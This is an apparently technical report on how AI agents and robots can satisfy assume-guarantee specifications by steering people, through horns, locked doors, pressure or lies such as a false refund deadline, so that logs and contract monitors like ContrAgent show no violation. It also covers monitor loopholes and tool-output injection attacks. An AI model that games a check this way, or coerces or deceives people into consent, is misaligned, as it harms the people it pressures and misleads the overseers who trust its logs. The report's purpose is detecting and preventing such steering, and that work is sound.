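# AI agents that steer people into satisfying the assumptions behind their guarantees

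## Guarantees that depend on how people behave

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. Engineers check a design against it by testing the system or by proving that every possible run complies. Specifications for systems that work among people usually have two parts. The guarantee (G) is what the system must achieve or avoid, and it applies only if the assumption (A), a condition on how the system's surroundings behave, holds. Together they form an assume-guarantee specification, "if A holds, then G holds", written A → G. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wiltsche, 2018) gives an example in which rescue robots visit each location in the search area repeatedly, on the assumption that their targets move no faster than 3 mph.

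When the surroundings include people, A is a claim about what people will do. An agent, meaning a system that chooses its own actions to pursue an objective, can influence whether that claim is true. It might satisfy A → G by blocking, frightening or deceiving people until they behave as A describes, and an inspector who checked only the specification would find nothing wrong. No established literature treats this failure under its own name. The closest work is in formal verification, where researchers have studied systems that break their own assumptions, and in human–robot interaction, where they have observed how people make room for machines.

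### Why designers cannot drop the assumption

*Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) uses the term "open system" for one whose environment neither the system nor its builder controls. It observes that no such system behaves as intended if the environment is hostile enough. For example, if a circuit's input wires should carry a 0 or a 1 but receive a voltage of one half, its output may fall outside the intended range. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) makes the same point about traffic. It says that the problem of giving guarantees for one agent without assuming anything about the others is "ill-posed".

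Work on mobile robots shows that stronger guarantees need stronger assumptions. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses a theorem prover to prove several kinds of safety. For stationary obstacles such as walls and furniture, it proves that the robot never collides with them. For moving obstacles, that guarantee usually requires the others to behave sensibly, since anyone can drive into a robot that has stopped in a corner. The paper therefore proves a weaker property called passive safety, which means that if a collision happens, the robot was standing still. This requires only a known limit on how fast the obstacles move. But a passively safe robot may still stop where an oncoming person can't avoid hitting it. Ruling that out requires also assuming a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for the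 other party.

Designers can also loosen the assumption without removing it. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) treats human behaviour as random and unknown in advance, and offers safety with high probability. Its guarantee still depends on, among other things, people holding each action constant from one time step to the next, as the robot does. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) has the robot plan for the worst thing a person might do, but only within bounds the designer sets, because a robot that prepared for every possible movement would be too cautious to be useful. People may well act outside those bounds. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) criticises existing models of human behaviour for ignoring whether a person has noticed the robot and whether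 they are willing to respond to it.

### A delivery robot in a hospital corridor

Suppose a robot carries medicines along a hospital corridor, in a lane marked on the floor. The hospital wants a guarantee, G, that every delivery will arrive within five minutes and that the robot will not touch anyone. The designers cannot promise G without assuming something about how people behave. Someone who steps out directly in front of the robot will either be hit or force an emergency stop, and enough emergency stops will make the delivery late. The designers therefore make an assumption, A, that nobody steps into the lane close in front of the robot.

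The five-minute limit is tight. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, simulate hospital transport with robots that travel at 54 metres a minute, compared with 72 for human porters. At that speed, a robot covers 270 metres in five minutes if it never stops or waits for a lift. Their simulation schedules lifts, charging and cleaning, but they state that it omits obstacle avoidance and interactions with pedestrians. Anyone who promised delivery times based on such a model would be relying on something like A, whether or not they had written it down.

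Even the weaker half of G needs an assumption about how people behave. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) reports that pedestrians in Seoul freely touched delivery robots, fiddled with their antennas and opened their food compartments, so a parked robot cannot guarantee that it will never come into contact with a passer-by.

### Three ways to satisfy the specification

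Logically, A → G fails in only one case out of four.

| | A holds | A fails |
|---|---|---|
| G achieved | satisfied | satisfied |
| G not achieved | violated | satisfied |

The designers have the top left cell in mind, where people keep clear of the lane and the robot delivers. They imagine people keeping clear unprompted, because nobody has a reason to step into the lane just then.

The right-hand column shows another way to satisfy the specification. Suppose the robot is already late, and it stops beside a busy doorway so that people walking round it step into the lane in front of it. A has now failed, so A → G is true even if the medicine arrives an hour later. This is called falsifying the assumption, which means that the agent makes A fail so that the specification is satisfied without G. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with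 a coach who promises the team's owners a win provided that no player is injured, and who then injures one in the last few minutes. In the paper's formal example, a system must answer each request at the next time step. The assumption is that requests never stop coming, but that no request is repeated before the last one has been answered. If the system never answers, those two conditions can't both hold, so the assumption fails and the specification is satisfied.

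The robot can also make A true. It sounds a loud horn all the way down the corridor, staff press themselves against the wall, nobody steps into the lane, and the medicine arrives in four minutes. Steering means acting so that people behave as the assumption says when they otherwise might not have. The result is in the top left cell, where A is true and G is achieved, as in the intended case.

Steering is therefore harder to detect than falsifying. A falsifying robot's log shows a failed assumption, and often a late delivery, that somebody can investigate, whereas a steering robot's log of A and G shows no failures. The usual repairs for falsifying don't help either. Bloem and colleagues review methods that rank outcomes with G above outcomes without it, even after A has failed, so the system still does better by achieving G. The robot with the horn also gets the top rank under these methods.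 It differs from the intended case in people's default behaviour, which is how they would have behaved if the robot had followed some stated reference policy, such as waiting until the lane was clear. Neither A nor G describes that behaviour.

### Restricting, pressuring, manipulating and informing

Restricting means steering people by removing options they had. The corridor robot might signal the building's control system to lock the ward doors while it passes, so that nobody can step out. St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, which brought in 21 transport robots in 2006, restricted people's use of its lifts in a similar way. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels* (2021), the robots were initially made to override all other lift users. A nurse moving a patient from recovery told researchers that a robot had ordered her out, and that she and the patient waited in the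 basement until it had finished. This priority was chosen by the people who set up the system rather than discovered by the robots.

Pressuring leaves the option in place but makes it more burdensome or frightening. The corridor robot might speed up whenever someone drifts towards the lane. The robots that Cheon and Shin followed in Seoul used a car horn or a polite recorded request to get people to clear the path. The robots rarely moved aside first, and people consistently gave way. This fieldwork led the two researchers to write of "robot privilege" in *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026). It covered two districts over two weeks, and they describe the findings on giving way as partial, so it cannot show how often people would have yielded to a silent robot.

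Some people would give way to a robot without being steered into it. *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (2016) reports an experiment in which people tended to let a robot pass first, even when that was not the best way to avoid a collision. The researchers attributed this to perceived danger. A machine's presence alone can evidently put pressure on people, even if it sounds no horn and nobody intends the pressure. This makes it harder to say what people do when left alone.

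Manipulation means steering people by deceiving them or by exploiting weaknesses in their judgment. For example, the corridor robot might announce that it is carrying blood for an emergency when it is carrying linen. Cases without a lie are harder to classify. The St. Olavs robots use a broad local dialect when they shout at people to move, and researchers there found that this made the robots funny and more easily accepted. Such charm makes an order easier to accept, but it is debatable whether it exploits a weakness in people's judgment.

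Informing changes behaviour only by giving people true, relevant information that they can ignore without added penalty. The corridor robot might project a light onto the floor showing where it will be in the next few seconds, and still brake as gently as ever for anyone who steps there. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends such cues, given early enough for people to respond, and also recommends that designers specify how the robot recovers when its assumptions about human motion fail. Both are needed, because if the robot does not brake for a person who ignores the light, the light is a threat, even if it is accurate. The recorded voice in Seoul is doubtful as a case of informing for the same reason, since its message was true but a pedestrian who ignored it could not count on the robot to go round.

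Informing people can make A true, just as sounding a horn can. Which kinds of influence a designer should accept is a separate question. The published accounts of the hospital and pavement cases describe behaviour that people had built in, but an agent trained on its own results could learn for itself that noise clears a path.

### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy that had held for years tended to break down when a government tried to base policy on them. The law is a rule of thumb rather than a theorem, and applying it to assumptions about people is an inference from how designers arrive at those assumptions.

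Suppose the hospital watches the corridor for a month while the robot waits whenever anyone is near. On 95 runs in 100, nobody steps in close in front. The designers have learned something about how people behave when the robot leaves them alone, and they conclude that A is reasonable. They treat A as a sign of an ordinary corridor, where the robot's guarantee barely inconveniences the staff. Then the robot starts to learn from its delivery times, and half a year later A holds on every run. The log of A looks the same whether the staff have got used to the lane or the robot has frightened them off that side of the corridor, so that they now take a longer way round through the next ward.

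This failure is easy to miss because A is true more often than before. The designers wrote A to describe how people behave when nobody is trying to influence them, and it stops being such a description when the agent gains by making it true. Whether the agent gains depends on its payoffs and the probabilities involved. If the agent can't influence people, or gains nothing by doing so, A can still describe them accurately.

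The 95 in 100 figure described how the staff behaved around a robot that waited, but the designers mistakenly treated it as a fact about the staff alone. Designers can infer little about one policy from a figure gathered under another unless they have a response model, which is a model in which people's behaviour depends on what the agent does.

### Where assume-guarantee reasoning came from

The method began with computer programs. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) wanted to prove facts about networks of processes (running programs) that communicate only by sending messages. They specified each process by a pair of assertions and derived the correctness of the network from those pairs. Abadi and Lamport credit Misra and Chandy with the first rule they know of for circular cases, in which each of two components behaves properly assuming that the other does.

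Two years later Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, dealt with programs that share memory, where one program can change a value while another is using it. He added two clauses to each program's specification. The rely condition states which changes by other programs the developer may count on, and the guarantee condition limits the changes the program may make. In one of his examples, several tasks search a list for the earliest entry with some property, and share a variable t that holds the position of the earliest one found so far. Each task relies on the others never to raise t, and guarantees never to raise it itself. If other programs violate the rely condition, the specification doesn't constrain what the program does. The idea has since spread under other names, and *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with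 full information* (2015) traces it through "design by contract" for software libraries to contracts for systems with physical parts.

Jones's method requires the developer to prove, before anyone develops the programs separately, that each program's guarantee condition is at least as strong as the other's rely condition. Every assumption about a program is therefore backed by that program's guarantee. The nurse in the corridor has given no guarantee. A nurse who keeps out of the lane may also be giving up the shortest way to a patient, whereas a search task loses nothing by never raising t. When programs have no interests of their own, it hardly matters how an assumption about them comes to be true.

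Later refinements kept the same setting. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport point out that the plain form A → G lets a system break its guarantee as long as the environment breaks the assumption afterwards. They require the guarantee to last at least one step longer than the assumption. Under this requirement, the corridor robot can't excuse hitting someone by then provoking a crowd into the lane. It can still use the horn, because the assumption and the guarantee then both hold throughout.

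Bloem and colleagues go further and make cooperation a goal, meaning that a system should, where possible, allow or help its environment to fulfil the assumptions. They are mainly thinking of a component inside a larger engineered system, and the advice is sound there. For a robot working among hospital staff, "help" could mean shining a light on the floor or locking a ward door.

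## Writing down what the guarantee assumes about people

Nobody can check whether an agent steered people into satisfying an assumption that was never written down. The designer's first task is therefore to find every assumption about human behaviour that the guarantee depends on, and to state each one precisely enough that an observation could show it is false.

### What published guarantees leave out

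Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed the assumptions researchers make about cyber-physical systems, physical machines under computer control such as cars and robots. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 and searched each for guarantees and for wording such as "assume", "given" or "provided that". For every assumption, they recorded which guarantee it supported and what the paper said would happen if the assumption failed, then tried to write it as a formula. They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and labelled the assumptions with 14 subject tags.

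More than half of the tags (53.8%) concerned the researchers' own models, for instance whether a model matches the real machine. Human behaviour was one of several tags that each made up less than 6%. This is partly because the survey left out research on how people interact with such systems. But Li and colleagues found a similar gap in subjects they did cover. Many guarantees depend on accurate sensors, but the researchers never state how accurate the sensors must be. Li and colleagues caution that page limits may explain some omissions.

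They also discarded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because nothing could count as a violation. "Staff will be sensible around the robot" has the same problem. A usable assumption is "Nobody steps into the lane less than two metres in front of the moving robot", because a camera could record somebody doing so.

A designer can look for unstated assumptions, which a search for tell-tale wording would miss, by taking each part of G and asking how a person could make it fail even if the robot did everything right. In the hospital corridor, a visitor could step in front of the robot, a porter could leave a trolley in the lane, or a child could touch the robot as it passed. For each of these, the designers must either assume it won't happen or build a robot that can cope when it does.

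### Never, eventually, in time, usually

Assumptions about people come in several logical forms, and different observations refute them.

| Form | Corridor example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Never (safety) | Nobody steps into the lane less than two metres in front of the moving robot | One person who does |
| Eventually (liveness) | Anyone standing in the lane leaves it at some point | No log of finite length, since the person might still leave |
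| Within a time limit | Anyone standing in the lane leaves within ten seconds of the robot stopping | One person who stays for eleven seconds |
| With a given probability | On at least 89 runs in 100, nobody steps in close | A large enough sample of runs |

A guarantee of delivery within five minutes has to assume that people move out of the robot's way within a set time, because someone who moves "eventually" may take an hour. But that time limit also gives the robot an incentive to hurry people. If a visitor would have taken twenty seconds to move and the limit is shorter, the assumption holds only if the robot gets them to move sooner.

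For assumptions that involve chance, Li and colleagues recommend stating both how often the guarantee holds and how confident the designers can be in that figure given limited data. The hospital saw 95 clear runs in 100. If the runs were independent, the designers can be 95% confident that at least 89 runs in 100 are clear, but not that at least 95 are. They should also record that the robot waited during the count. This is part of the assumption that Li and colleagues call "no distribution shift", which means that conditions in use match those in the data.

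### The standard for road users

IEEE 2846-2022, an automated driving standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions that designers must consider about how other road users may behave. In its overview, IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The assumptions are limits on movement, such as a maximum speed and a maximum response time for a pedestrian at a crossing, who may be crossing against the signal.

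The same overview lists studies in which the top speed of pedestrians ranges from 1.8 metres a second when walking to 12.4 when running. A car that assumes the lower figure can pass much closer to pedestrians than one that assumes the higher. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) takes its limits from traffic data. IEEE's working group has since added a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, on choosing and validating such limits.

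*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that the standard leaves open how the vehicle's own intended behaviour affects the assumptions it needs. This is the important gap for steering people, because the car's behaviour affects whether pedestrians are willing to step off the kerb, though it hardly affects their top speed. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard neither prescribes how the vehicle should behave nor sets a procedure for assessing conformity. If a car drove so aggressively that pedestrians stayed on the pavement, every assumed limit on their movement would be satisfied.

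### Predictions about strangers and duties of staff

An assumption about hospital visitors is a prediction. Visitors haven't agreed to stay out of the lane, so if one steps into it, the designers predicted wrongly and the visitor isn't at fault. An assumption about porters can rest on a duty if the hospital has trained them to keep trolleys out of the lane and they have accepted the rule. If a porter then leaves a trolley there, the ward manager can raise it with him.

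Phan-Minh and colleagues use both kinds in their assume-guarantee profiles for vehicles, which pair what a vehicle assumes about others with what it guarantees. In their sample rules, a car assumes that others won't make a collision inevitable and that they will often, though not always, obey traffic law. It guarantees that it won't make a collision inevitable and that it will obey the law except to avoid a collision or to get out of a deadlock safely. An agent is blameworthy if it breaks its own guarantee and this makes another agent's assumption fail, with an unwanted result. Under this definition, the visitor in the corridor isn't blameworthy, because the visitor never gave a guarantee.

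Drivers are obliged to obey traffic law, but designers who assume that they will must still estimate how often they do. Likewise, the hospital should record what the porters agreed to, including exceptions such as emergencies, and how often they keep to the agreement.

If a porter has agreed to keep trolleys out of the lane, a robot can reasonably remind him of the rule or report a trolley left there. Visitors have made no such agreement, so the robot must plan around them. The porter's agreement also does not cover sounding a horn at him from close range.

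### Contracts that software can check

An agent built on a language model acts on the world mainly by calling tools, such as a function that issues a refund. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a program that checks those calls against assume-guarantee contracts. ContrAgent uses a trace, the ordered record of the agent's actions with their arguments and results.

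A contract describes the trace using predicates, which are tests with a yes-or-no answer. Call(refund) is true when the agent calls the refund tool. In(yes) is true when the user's input matches the pattern "yes". In ContrAgent, predicates about the agent's own calls belong to the agent, and predicates about user input, tool results and permissions belong to the environment. An assumption may use only the environment's predicates, while a guarantee may use both kinds.

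The contracts are formulas in linear temporal logic on finite traces, which adds "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic and applies to sequences that end. For example, a rule that a refund may come only after a policy check is:

(not Call(refund) until Call(check)) or (always not Call(refund))

The part after "or" covers sessions without a refund. ContrAgent checks each formula against the trace one step at a time, without using a language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict.

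Each contract has one of three verdicts at any moment. IDLE means the assumption has failed permanently, so nothing later in the session could satisfy it. FAIL means the guarantee has failed permanently but the assumption has not. ACTIVE covers every other case, including when the agent still has time to meet an obligation. Suppose a contract has no assumption and limits refunds to $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund, the verdict becomes FAIL and ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves. If the contract instead requires a confirmation message after each refund, the verdict stays ACTIVE while the message is outstanding and becomes FAIL if the session ends without it.

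When an assumption fails, the contract no longer requires the agent to meet its guarantee, but ContrAgent reports which contract was involved and whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. In a live session, it can also withhold a user input or tool result that violates an assumption, although it can't undo what the tool has already done.

The definitions leave one loophole for finished sessions. If the complete trace violates the assumption, the final verdict is IDLE, even if the agent broke its guarantee earlier. Abadi and Lamport's requirement that the guarantee outlast the assumption would close it. The loophole matters less in a live session, where ContrAgent blocks a forbidden call when the agent proposes it.

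The reported results for ContrAgent are good. On SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, an unsupervised agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of the permitted tasks but held back on only 32% of the forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, it completed 90% and held back on 98%. Putting the procedures in the agent's prompt gave 64% and 94%, and having a second language model judge every call gave 24% and 98%. Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that plant text in tool outputs to redirect the agent. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%.

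Another of their tests shows how much a check on outcomes alone can miss. Claude 3.7 reached the correct final state on all four attempts in 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but in every one of those tasks it broke a procedural rule at least once. Most of these violations were of a minor rule against sending text and calling a tool in the same turn. The experiments all measured the agent's conduct, but not whether it had induced the user to say something.

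### "The customer confirms the refund"

Many service agents need a customer's consent before they act. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated customer-service conversations, tells the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and "obtain explicit user confirmation (yes)". A shop could write a similar contract for refunds in ContrAgent's notation:

Assumption: eventually In(yes)

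Guarantee: (not Call(refund) until In(yes)) and (eventually Call(refund))

In words, if the customer confirms at some point, the agent issues the refund, and does not issue it before the confirmation.

Suppose a customer's $42 headphones arrive scratched. In one conversation, the agent tells her that she can keep them and get $20 back or return them for a full refund, and that she can take her time. She answers yes to the $20. In another, the agent doesn't mention returns and falsely tells her that the $20 offer ends in one minute, and she again answers yes. In both cases, In(yes) becomes true and a refund call for $20 follows. The contract gives the same verdict both times because it tests whether she confirmed, not how the agent got her to confirm. ContrAgent assigns In(yes) to the environment because the customer typed the word, even if the agent's lie led her to type it.

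The shop could also test what the agent writes, since ContrAgent has a predicate for text in the agent's output. Banning the phrase "offer ends" would catch this lie, but it would also block mentions of real deadlines and miss the same lie in other words. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that harms in free-form text need a separate check on content.

Other systems record less. The trace in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) contains only tool calls, their arguments and their results. The paper reports no violations in 207 tasks, including airline tasks from *τ²-Bench*. But none of its 24 airline rules requires the customer's confirmation, which is not a tool call, so an agent could comply with all of them without asking the customer anything.

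A full transcript is better evidence. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) includes one in which a customer opens by asking to cancel a flight booked by mistake, and the agent later asks for a "yes" before cancelling. A reviewer can see that the customer wanted the cancellation before the agent wrote anything. The transcript of the headphones conversation would show the one-minute deadline, but the reviewer would need the shop's records to discover that it was false. The shop should therefore write the circumstances into the assumption: the customer confirms after the agent has truthfully stated the amount, the alternatives and the right to decline.

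### A form for each assumption

This report proposes the form below, filled in for three of the assumptions above. The default behaviour should be listed with the reference policy under which it was measured, or marked as unknown. The agent should not be able to influence whoever checks the assumption. Even ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report events faithfully. The last row should name a response that the agent can carry out without the person's cooperation, even if the agent's own task suffers.

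| | Visitors in the corridor | Porters' trolleys | Refund for the headphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Nobody steps into the lane less than two metres in front of the moving robot | No trolley stays in the lane for more than a minute | The customer confirms after truthfully hearing the amount, the alternatives and the right to decline |
| Who is bound | Nobody: this is a prediction about visitors | Trained porters, who have accepted the rule except in emergencies | Nobody: this is a prediction about customers |
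| What they do by default | Keep clear on 95 runs in 100, past a robot that waits | Unknown until the hospital counts trolleys without the robot running | Unknown until the shop counts acceptances of an offer with no deadline |
| Who checks it | Hospital staff, using a camera the robot cannot control | The ward manager | A reviewer with the transcripts and the shop's records |
| What the agent does if it fails | Brakes, and delivers late if necessary | Waits and reports the trolley | Issues no refund and leaves the offer open |

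## Finding the ways an agent can make the assumption true

An assumption about people is within an agent's reach if the agent could make it true more often by acting differently. Designers can find some of these cases by calculation alone, because people must satisfy the assumption if the agent removes their other options. Designers need a model of how people respond, or an experiment with people, to find pressure and manipulation.

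### What a game against people can find

Synthesis means constructing a controller automatically from a specification. Synthesis programs usually treat this as a game in which the system and its environment take turns, and the system must satisfy the specification whatever the environment does. The rules list the moves the environment can make in each state, but not which ones it is likely to choose.

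Designers can use the same game to check A, although this check is derived from the standard setup and is not a published method. They replace the whole specification with A and ask whether the agent can win. The program begins with the set of states in which A has failed. It adds every state from which people can reach the set at their next move whatever the agent does, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. If the starting state is not in the final set, the agent can guarantee A.

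In the hospital corridor, people can step into the lane as long as a ward door is open. The horn doesn't change the calculation, because someone who hears it can still step out. But if the robot can signal the building to lock the doors, people no longer have that move and the robot wins. The program might also find sequences of door and lift commands that the designers had never considered. It would also report that a robot that never moves satisfies A, because nobody can then step in front of a moving robot. This solution is harmless, and the designers can exclude it by requiring both A and the delivery.

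If the agent can't win this game, it can't force people to comply. But it may still be able to frighten or deceive them into complying, because people in the game are free to ignore any threat or lie.

Robotics researchers use similar games against a worst-case person, but they want to limit what that person can do. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, notes that the standard game lets the person take any action at any time, which can make a robot too defensive to work efficiently. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026) makes the same criticism of a pursuit game between an indoor robot and a person. The usual remedy is to use predictions to narrow down what the person might do. When those predictions depend on the robot's own plan, the game's solution can include the robot pressuring the person.

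### Response models

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, write a response model for a pedestrian and a self-driving car:

y(t+1) = f(y(t), x(t), u(t), ν(t))

Here y is the pedestrian's position and speed, x is the car's, u is the car's acceleration and steering, and ν is random noise that represents the pedestrian's intentions. If the pedestrian ignored the car, x and u would not appear in the formula.

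Each way of steering affects the formula differently. Restricting removes some of the values that y(t+1) could take. Pressuring leaves them all possible but makes some of them less likely when u is aggressive. Modeling manipulation requires another variable for what the person believes, such as how long they think a refund offer will last. A model without that variable can't show the effect of a lie, however much data the designers fit it to.

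*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) describes two common types of model. In game-theoretic models, the person works out which response to the robot best serves their own interests. In latent-variable models, the person's behaviour depends on something hidden that the robot's actions can change, such as whether a driver is aggressive or defensive.

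It helps if the model also records what the person would have done otherwise. Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, separate the goal a person had at first from the goal they choose once the robot has chosen its own:

P(final goal | robot's goal) = the sum, over all original goals, of P(final goal | original goal, robot's goal) × P(original goal)

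The first factor, the response model, favours goals that are near the person, far from the robot's goal and close to the original goal. A designer can use it to estimate how often the robot will change somebody's mind, which a prediction of the final goal alone would not show.

The same work shows that a robot can influence people without a response model. Twenty-one people collected diamonds on a screen alongside three virtual robots. The first robot went for the nearest diamond and ignored the person. The second avoided whichever diamond the person seemed to want, and the third used the response model. Participants rated how often they had changed their choice of diamond because of the robot, on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement. The first robot scored 3.7, the second 1.7 and the third 2.7. Teams also collected the most diamonds with the first robot, averaging 18.9 against 15.2 and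 17.1, because people worked around it, but only 19% of participants ranked it first.

The model has to come from data that show how people respond to the agent. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* uses a model of human behaviour trained on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present. Its simulated people can react to a robot's position and speed, but only as pedestrians react to one another. A designer who used this model to check whether a robot could pressure people with its horn would find no effect, because the training data contain no robots or horns. The paper's theory does allow for a model that includes the robot's actions.

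### The policy-change test

To test whether an assumption is within the agent's reach, designers change the agent's policy, hold everything else fixed, and see whether A holds more or less often. In symbols, they estimate

P(A | π₁) − P(A | π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy and π₁ is the policy they are examining.

Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's policy influential if people behave differently around it and the robot also earns more reward than before. The policy-change test leaves out the reward condition, because an agent can steer people without gaining from it. Sagheb and colleagues also mention studies that measured influence by removing the robot. That wouldn't work in the corridor, where A is about people in front of a moving robot.

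In a simulation, designers can hold everything else fixed by reusing the same random noise, so each simulated pedestrian has the same intentions under both policies. In a real hospital, they have to assign policies to runs at random. Suppose the robot waits on 100 runs and uses its horn on another 100, and A holds on 95 of the waiting runs and all of the horn runs. If the policy made no difference, all five failures would fall among the waiting runs only about 3% of the time, so this result is fairly good evidence that the horn matters. Smaller effects take more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 95% to 99%, at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need about 285 runs under each policy.

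Staff who were startled on Monday may keep away from the lane on Tuesday, even if the robot is waiting quietly that day. This would make the two policies look more alike than they are. The hospital can reduce the problem by assigning policies to whole wards for several weeks instead of to single runs.

*Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. People walked towards a target while a virtual robot crossed their path, and the researchers varied a parameter for the robot's consideration towards others. Participants' average avoidance score was 0.29 at one setting and between 0.20 and 0.22 in the other three conditions. If a guarantee assumed that people would steer clear of this robot, the robot could therefore partly make that assumption true through its own behaviour.

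A difference between two policies doesn't show how the agent caused it. Designers can find out more by changing one thing at a time, as in these examples for the three assumptions on the form.

| Assumption | What to change | What to hold fixed | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steps into the lane close in front of the moving robot | Silence the horn, then separately disconnect the door locks | Ward, time of day, route and speed | Runs on which somebody steps in |
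| No trolley stays in the lane for more than a minute | Stop the robot approaching porters | Number of trolleys and the porters' training | Trolleys that stay too long |
| The customer confirms after truthfully hearing the amount, the alternatives and the right to decline | Remove deadlines and repeated requests | Product, fault and amount offered | Customers who say yes |

An agent can produce a positive result just by informing people, so a positive result isn't proof of wrongdoing. If the result is negative, it covers only the policies the designers tried. An agent that keeps learning may find others, so the designers should repeat the test when its policy changes.

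### Safety margins that change with the policy

Research has found the same dependence in conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning past errors into a safety margin. Suppose a car's designers predict the paths of 100 pedestrians and record the greatest distance each one strays from the prediction. To be right 95% of the time, they take the 96th smallest of those distances, say two metres, and have the car stay at least that far from wherever it predicts the next pedestrian will be. The method needs no theory of how people walk, but it requires the next pedestrian to be like the first 100.

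A new driving policy breaks that requirement. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example that how people crossed in front of a slow car is a poor guide to what they will do when the car accelerates. They call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because the margin determines how the car drives, which in turn determines the margin it needs. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls the change in other agents' behaviour an "endogenous distribution shift", meaning one that comes from a change in the controller rather than from outside. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) deals with this shift by simulating how people would respond to each new plan and recalculating the margin.

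Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead put a limit on how much people can change. They assume a constant β such that

largest change in the pedestrian's position ≤ β × largest change in the car's controls

Each time the policy changes, they add this amount to the measured margin. If β is half a metre per unit of control and the new policy differs by at most 0.4 units, the margin grows by 20 centimetres. They then collect data under the new policy and repeat. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this kind of correction to teams of agents that share the calculation.

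A designer could treat β as a rough measure of reach, since a β of zero would mean that the car's driving doesn't affect where the pedestrian goes. But the formula assumes that small changes in driving have proportionately small effects. A pedestrian either crosses or stays on the pavement, so a slightly faster car might change that decision and move them by the width of a road.

The correction also preserves the guarantee but doesn't protect the pedestrian. Suppose the new policy frightens people so much that they stand still at the kerb. They then stray less from their predicted paths, so the next measurement produces a smaller margin, which lets the car drive closer to them. The procedure would count this as an improvement, just as it would count more accurate predictions.

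### SLIDE: an assumption that depends on the robot's plan

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) presents SLIDE, a method meant to let a robot influence people when it is safe to do so. In simulation, a robot arm and a human arm share a table with two mugs and two bottles. Each arm has to reach an object without hitting the other, and neither is given the other's target.

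They begin with a worst-case game, which they call a reach-avoid game because the robot must reach a target and avoid a collision. Each state x of the two arms has a value V(x):

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over u_R of max over u_H in U_H of V(next x) } }

The function g is positive when the arms have collided, and l is zero or negative when the robot has reached an object. U_H is the set of all movements the human arm can make. In the innermost part of the formula, the human chooses the movement u_H that is worst for the robot, and the robot chooses the movement u_R that does best against it. The term l lets the robot finish once it reaches an object, and g makes the value positive if the arms collide on the way. If V(x) is zero or less, the robot can reach an object safely from x whatever the person does.

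The guarantee therefore assumes that the person's movements stay within U_H. In this game, U_H comes from the strength of the human arm's joints, so the robot can't make the assumption any truer. But the robot also has to plan for a person who is trying to crash into it.

SLIDE replaces U_H with a smaller set, U_H(u_R), that depends on the robot's plan. It constructs the set as follows:

1. A neural network takes the recent movements of both arms and the robot's plan for the next two seconds. It predicts several ways in which the person might move over the next second, and gives each one a probability.
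2. SLIDE discards any predicted behaviour whose probability is below a threshold.
3. For each one that remains, it finds the smallest and largest movements among the likely trajectories.
4. It combines these ranges into U_H(u_R), and the simulated person in the game may choose only from that set.

The game tracks the predicted probabilities as well as the positions of the arms, so the robot can plan for how its predictions will change. Pandya and colleagues trained the robot by reinforcement learning, using trial and error against a simulated opponent.

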